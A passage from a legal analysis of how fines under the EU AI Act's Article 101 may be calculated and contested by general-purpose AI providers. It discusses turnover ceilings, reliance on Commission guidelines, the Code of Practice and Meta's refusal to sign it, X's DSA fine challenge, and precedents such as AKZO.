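| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Ceiling | Ceiling as a share of turnover |
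|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15 percent |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3 percent |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million | 3 percent |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3 percent |

A small developer risks a much larger fine relative to its size than a large one does. When it sets a fine within the ceiling, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

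The ceiling on the fine probably depends on turnover in the year before the decision, as it did when the Commission fined X under the DSA. If a fast-growing company's turnover is €10 billion when it breaks the rules and €60 billion in the year before the Commission fines it, the ceiling would be €1.8 billion rather than €300 million.

It is also unclear whose turnover counts. Suppose an AI laboratory earns €2 billion a year and belongs to a group that earns €300 billion. The maximum fine is €60 million if only the laboratory's turnover counts and €9 billion if the whole group's does. The DSA defines turnover using the EU's merger rules, which add up the turnover of a whole group. Article 101 of the AI Act has no such reference. The Court has also used the group approach for the GDPR, so a well-advised company should expect the Commission to try it here, but the argument from legal certainty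 against it is fairly strong.

A third uncertainty is whether each breach has its own ceiling on fines. The Commission applied the DSA's ceiling to each of X's three infringements separately. If it did the same for breaches of all four duties in Article 55(1), a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could in theory be fined up to €2.4 billion. The provider could argue that Article 101 sets a single ceiling because it refers to infringing "the relevant provisions", in the plural.

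The Commission may fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without first issuing a formal order. It may also fine a provider for ignoring an order under Article 93. In that case the provider has already received the Commission's interpretation in writing, so it can still argue that the interpretation is wrong, but not that it was unforeseeable.

### Relying on the guidelines

The Commission said in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) that its guidelines aimed "to provide legal certainty". Providers will quote that statement if the Commission later changes its interpretation of the Act.

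In *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court held that an authority that publishes rules on how it will act limits its own discretion, and that departing from those rules can breach equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. The Commission's guidelines on AI models may well bind it in this limited way. Suppose a company adapts another developer's model using a quarter of the original training computation, which is below the guidelines' one-third test for becoming a provider. If a court later rejected that test, the company would have a provider's duties from then on, and in principle would have had them before the ruling too. But the Commission could hardly fine the company for having followed the Commission's own test.

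Under EU law, this protection requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from the competent authority. The Commission's guidelines contain several reservations, including that it will always have to assess each case individually and that it may amend or withdraw the guidelines after a court ruling. A number such as one-third is more precise, and so a better basis for reliance, than a general remark about significant changes in a model's risk.

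Draft guidance gives a provider weak grounds for claiming that it could not foresee a stricter reading. Two of the pipe companies had cooperated with the Commission while its leniency policy was still a draft, and the Court held that they could not rely on a text that was clearly not final. The same objection would apply to a provider that failed to report a privacy breach because the Commission's draft guidance on incidents covers only large-scale infringements. The draft would still help the provider on the question of fault, because if the Commission thought such a breach did not need reporting, it is difficult to call the provider negligent for thinking the same.

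The same test applies to what AI Office staff say in private compliance dialogues. A written answer to a specific question, from someone with authority to give it, might create a legitimate expectation, but a sympathetic remark in a video call would not. No assurance protects a company for long after a court has ruled the other way.

The Commission's promises also leave a gap in national courts, because they do not limit what a separate party, such as a consumer association, can claim under a national law.

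### Signatories of the Code, and Meta

Article 101 requires the Commission to take a provider's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets a fine. The guidelines state only that the Commission "may" do so, depending on the circumstances. A court would follow Article 101. Neither text specifies how much the commitments should reduce the fine.

The Code probably helps a provider more by making negligence hard to prove. If a court decides in 2030 that a simultaneous sell-off by fifty banks' trading programs is a systemic risk, a signatory that had considered that risk under Measure 2.1 and rejected it can say that it followed a procedure the Commission judged adequate. A signatory that had not looked for such risks would have little protection, because signing the Code does not prove that it followed the procedure.

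Where the Code goes further than the Act, breaking a commitment in the Code does not in itself infringe the Act, and Article 101 allows fines only for infringing the Act or failing to comply with the Commission's requests and measures.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, PPC Land reported. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Refusing is lawful, and Meta has the same duties under Article 55 as a signatory. But according to the guidelines, a company that hasn't signed has to explain its own measures, for instance in a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's.

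Meta will have avoided some unnecessary work if it is right about the Code, but if a court finds that Article 55 requires a measure the Code describes, Meta will be in a worse position than a company that had never heard of the measure. Meta could hardly call the ruling unforeseeable, because it had studied the measure and publicly rejected it. Kaplan's statement shows that Meta held its view sincerely, which might make the infringement look less grave, but the test of fault does not depend on sincerity.

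If a court required something that is in neither the Code nor the guidelines, Meta and the signatories could make the same argument that they could not have foreseen it. The signatories' only advantage would be a stronger claim to a reduced fine.

### X's challenge to its DSA fine

The EU courts may address these questions under the DSA first. The European Commission fined X €45 million for selling "verified" badges to accounts it had not properly verified, €35 million for a poor advertising archive and €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to data (*Commission Decision of 5.12.2025*, 2025).

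X argued that the DSA's wording was vague, that the Commission had stretched it, and that there was neither case law nor guidance. The Commission answered that the law allowed it to issue guidelines on deceptive design but did not oblige it to. It said that if it had to publish guidance before acting, it could not enforce the law for a long time, and that companies must work out their new duties themselves from the day these start to apply. The Commission accepted that the DSA's novelty was a reason to reduce the fines, but did not say by how much.

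Three actions reached the General Court on 16 February 2026. According to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* (2026), they come from X's operating companies, from X.AI Holdings and from Elon Musk personally. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) summarises the arguments of X.AI Holdings, and several would be useful to an AI provider:

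- The Commission gave an "unlawfully broad interpretation" to the rules on the advertising archive and on data access, adding obligations that the articles do not contain.
- It extended the ban on deceptive design beyond the "free and informed decisions" that the article protects, and infringed the freedom to conduct a business.
- It treated separate companies as one economic unit without a basis in the DSA.
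- It did not account for the novelty of the alleged infringement.

The last argument looks odd, since the decision lists novelty as a mitigating factor. X.AI Holdings may mean that the Commission gave novelty too little weight, but that is hard to check without a calculation.

If X's case moves as fast as Amazon's did, the General Court will rule around July 2028, probably before it hears any challenge to a fine under the AI Act. A ruling for X on the breadth of the duties would help AI providers a great deal. They would learn less from a ruling against X, because few breaches of Article 55 would be as clear as selling a "verified" badge without verification. That is deceptive on almost any reading, so judges could uphold the fine for it without deciding how vague a duty may be.

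### A broad reading with a small fine

Judges who accept the broad reading but consider the fine unfair can uphold the finding of an infringement and use their unlimited jurisdiction to reduce the fine.

The Court did something like this in *AKZO* (C-62/86, 1991). A chemicals company had set very low prices to drive out a competitor, and the Court set out when such prices are illegal. It cut the fine from 10 million to 7.5 million ecus (the euro's predecessor), partly because the law in this field had never been precise. The Commission has gone further on its own initiative. In 2001 it fined Deutsche Post a symbolic €1,000 for intercepting mail from abroad, because the legal position had been unclear. In 2014 it found that Motorola had abused its patents but imposed no fine.

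AstraZeneca got no such benefit from novelty, most likely because misleading a patent office is wrong whatever competition law says, while reasonable people could disagree about how low a price may lawfully be. An AI provider that hid test results showing a serious danger would resemble AstraZeneca. A provider that measured its model's bias, found that weaker models were at least as biased, and concluded that the risk was not systemic could fairly claim the same treatment as AKZO, even if a court later rejected its conclusion.

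Judges will probably prefer reducing a fine to cancelling it. Suppose a provider saved €20 million a year for four years by not running the tests that Article 55 turns out to require. If a court cancels its fine, the provider is €80 million better off than a rival that ran them. If the court halves a fine of €100 million, the provider is still €30 million better off. The Commission treats such savings as a reason for a higher fine, and judges who care about deterrence will notice them too. Cancellation is more plausible where the provider had followed a precise statement by the Commission, or where the text clearly supported the provider's reading.

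If courts can set a small fine, broad readings could become more common. A judge who worries about punishing a company for breaching an unclear duty may be tempted to read the duty narrowly, but has less reason to do so if the first company fined under the broad reading will pay little.

The amount of that first fine would hardly matter to other providers. Once the judgment is public, none of them can call the reading unforeseeable or get a lower fine because it is new. The Commission could also order them to change or withdraw their models at once, since such orders are not punishments and Article 49 does not limit them. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion that kept ignoring the clarified duty would then risk the full €600 million fine.
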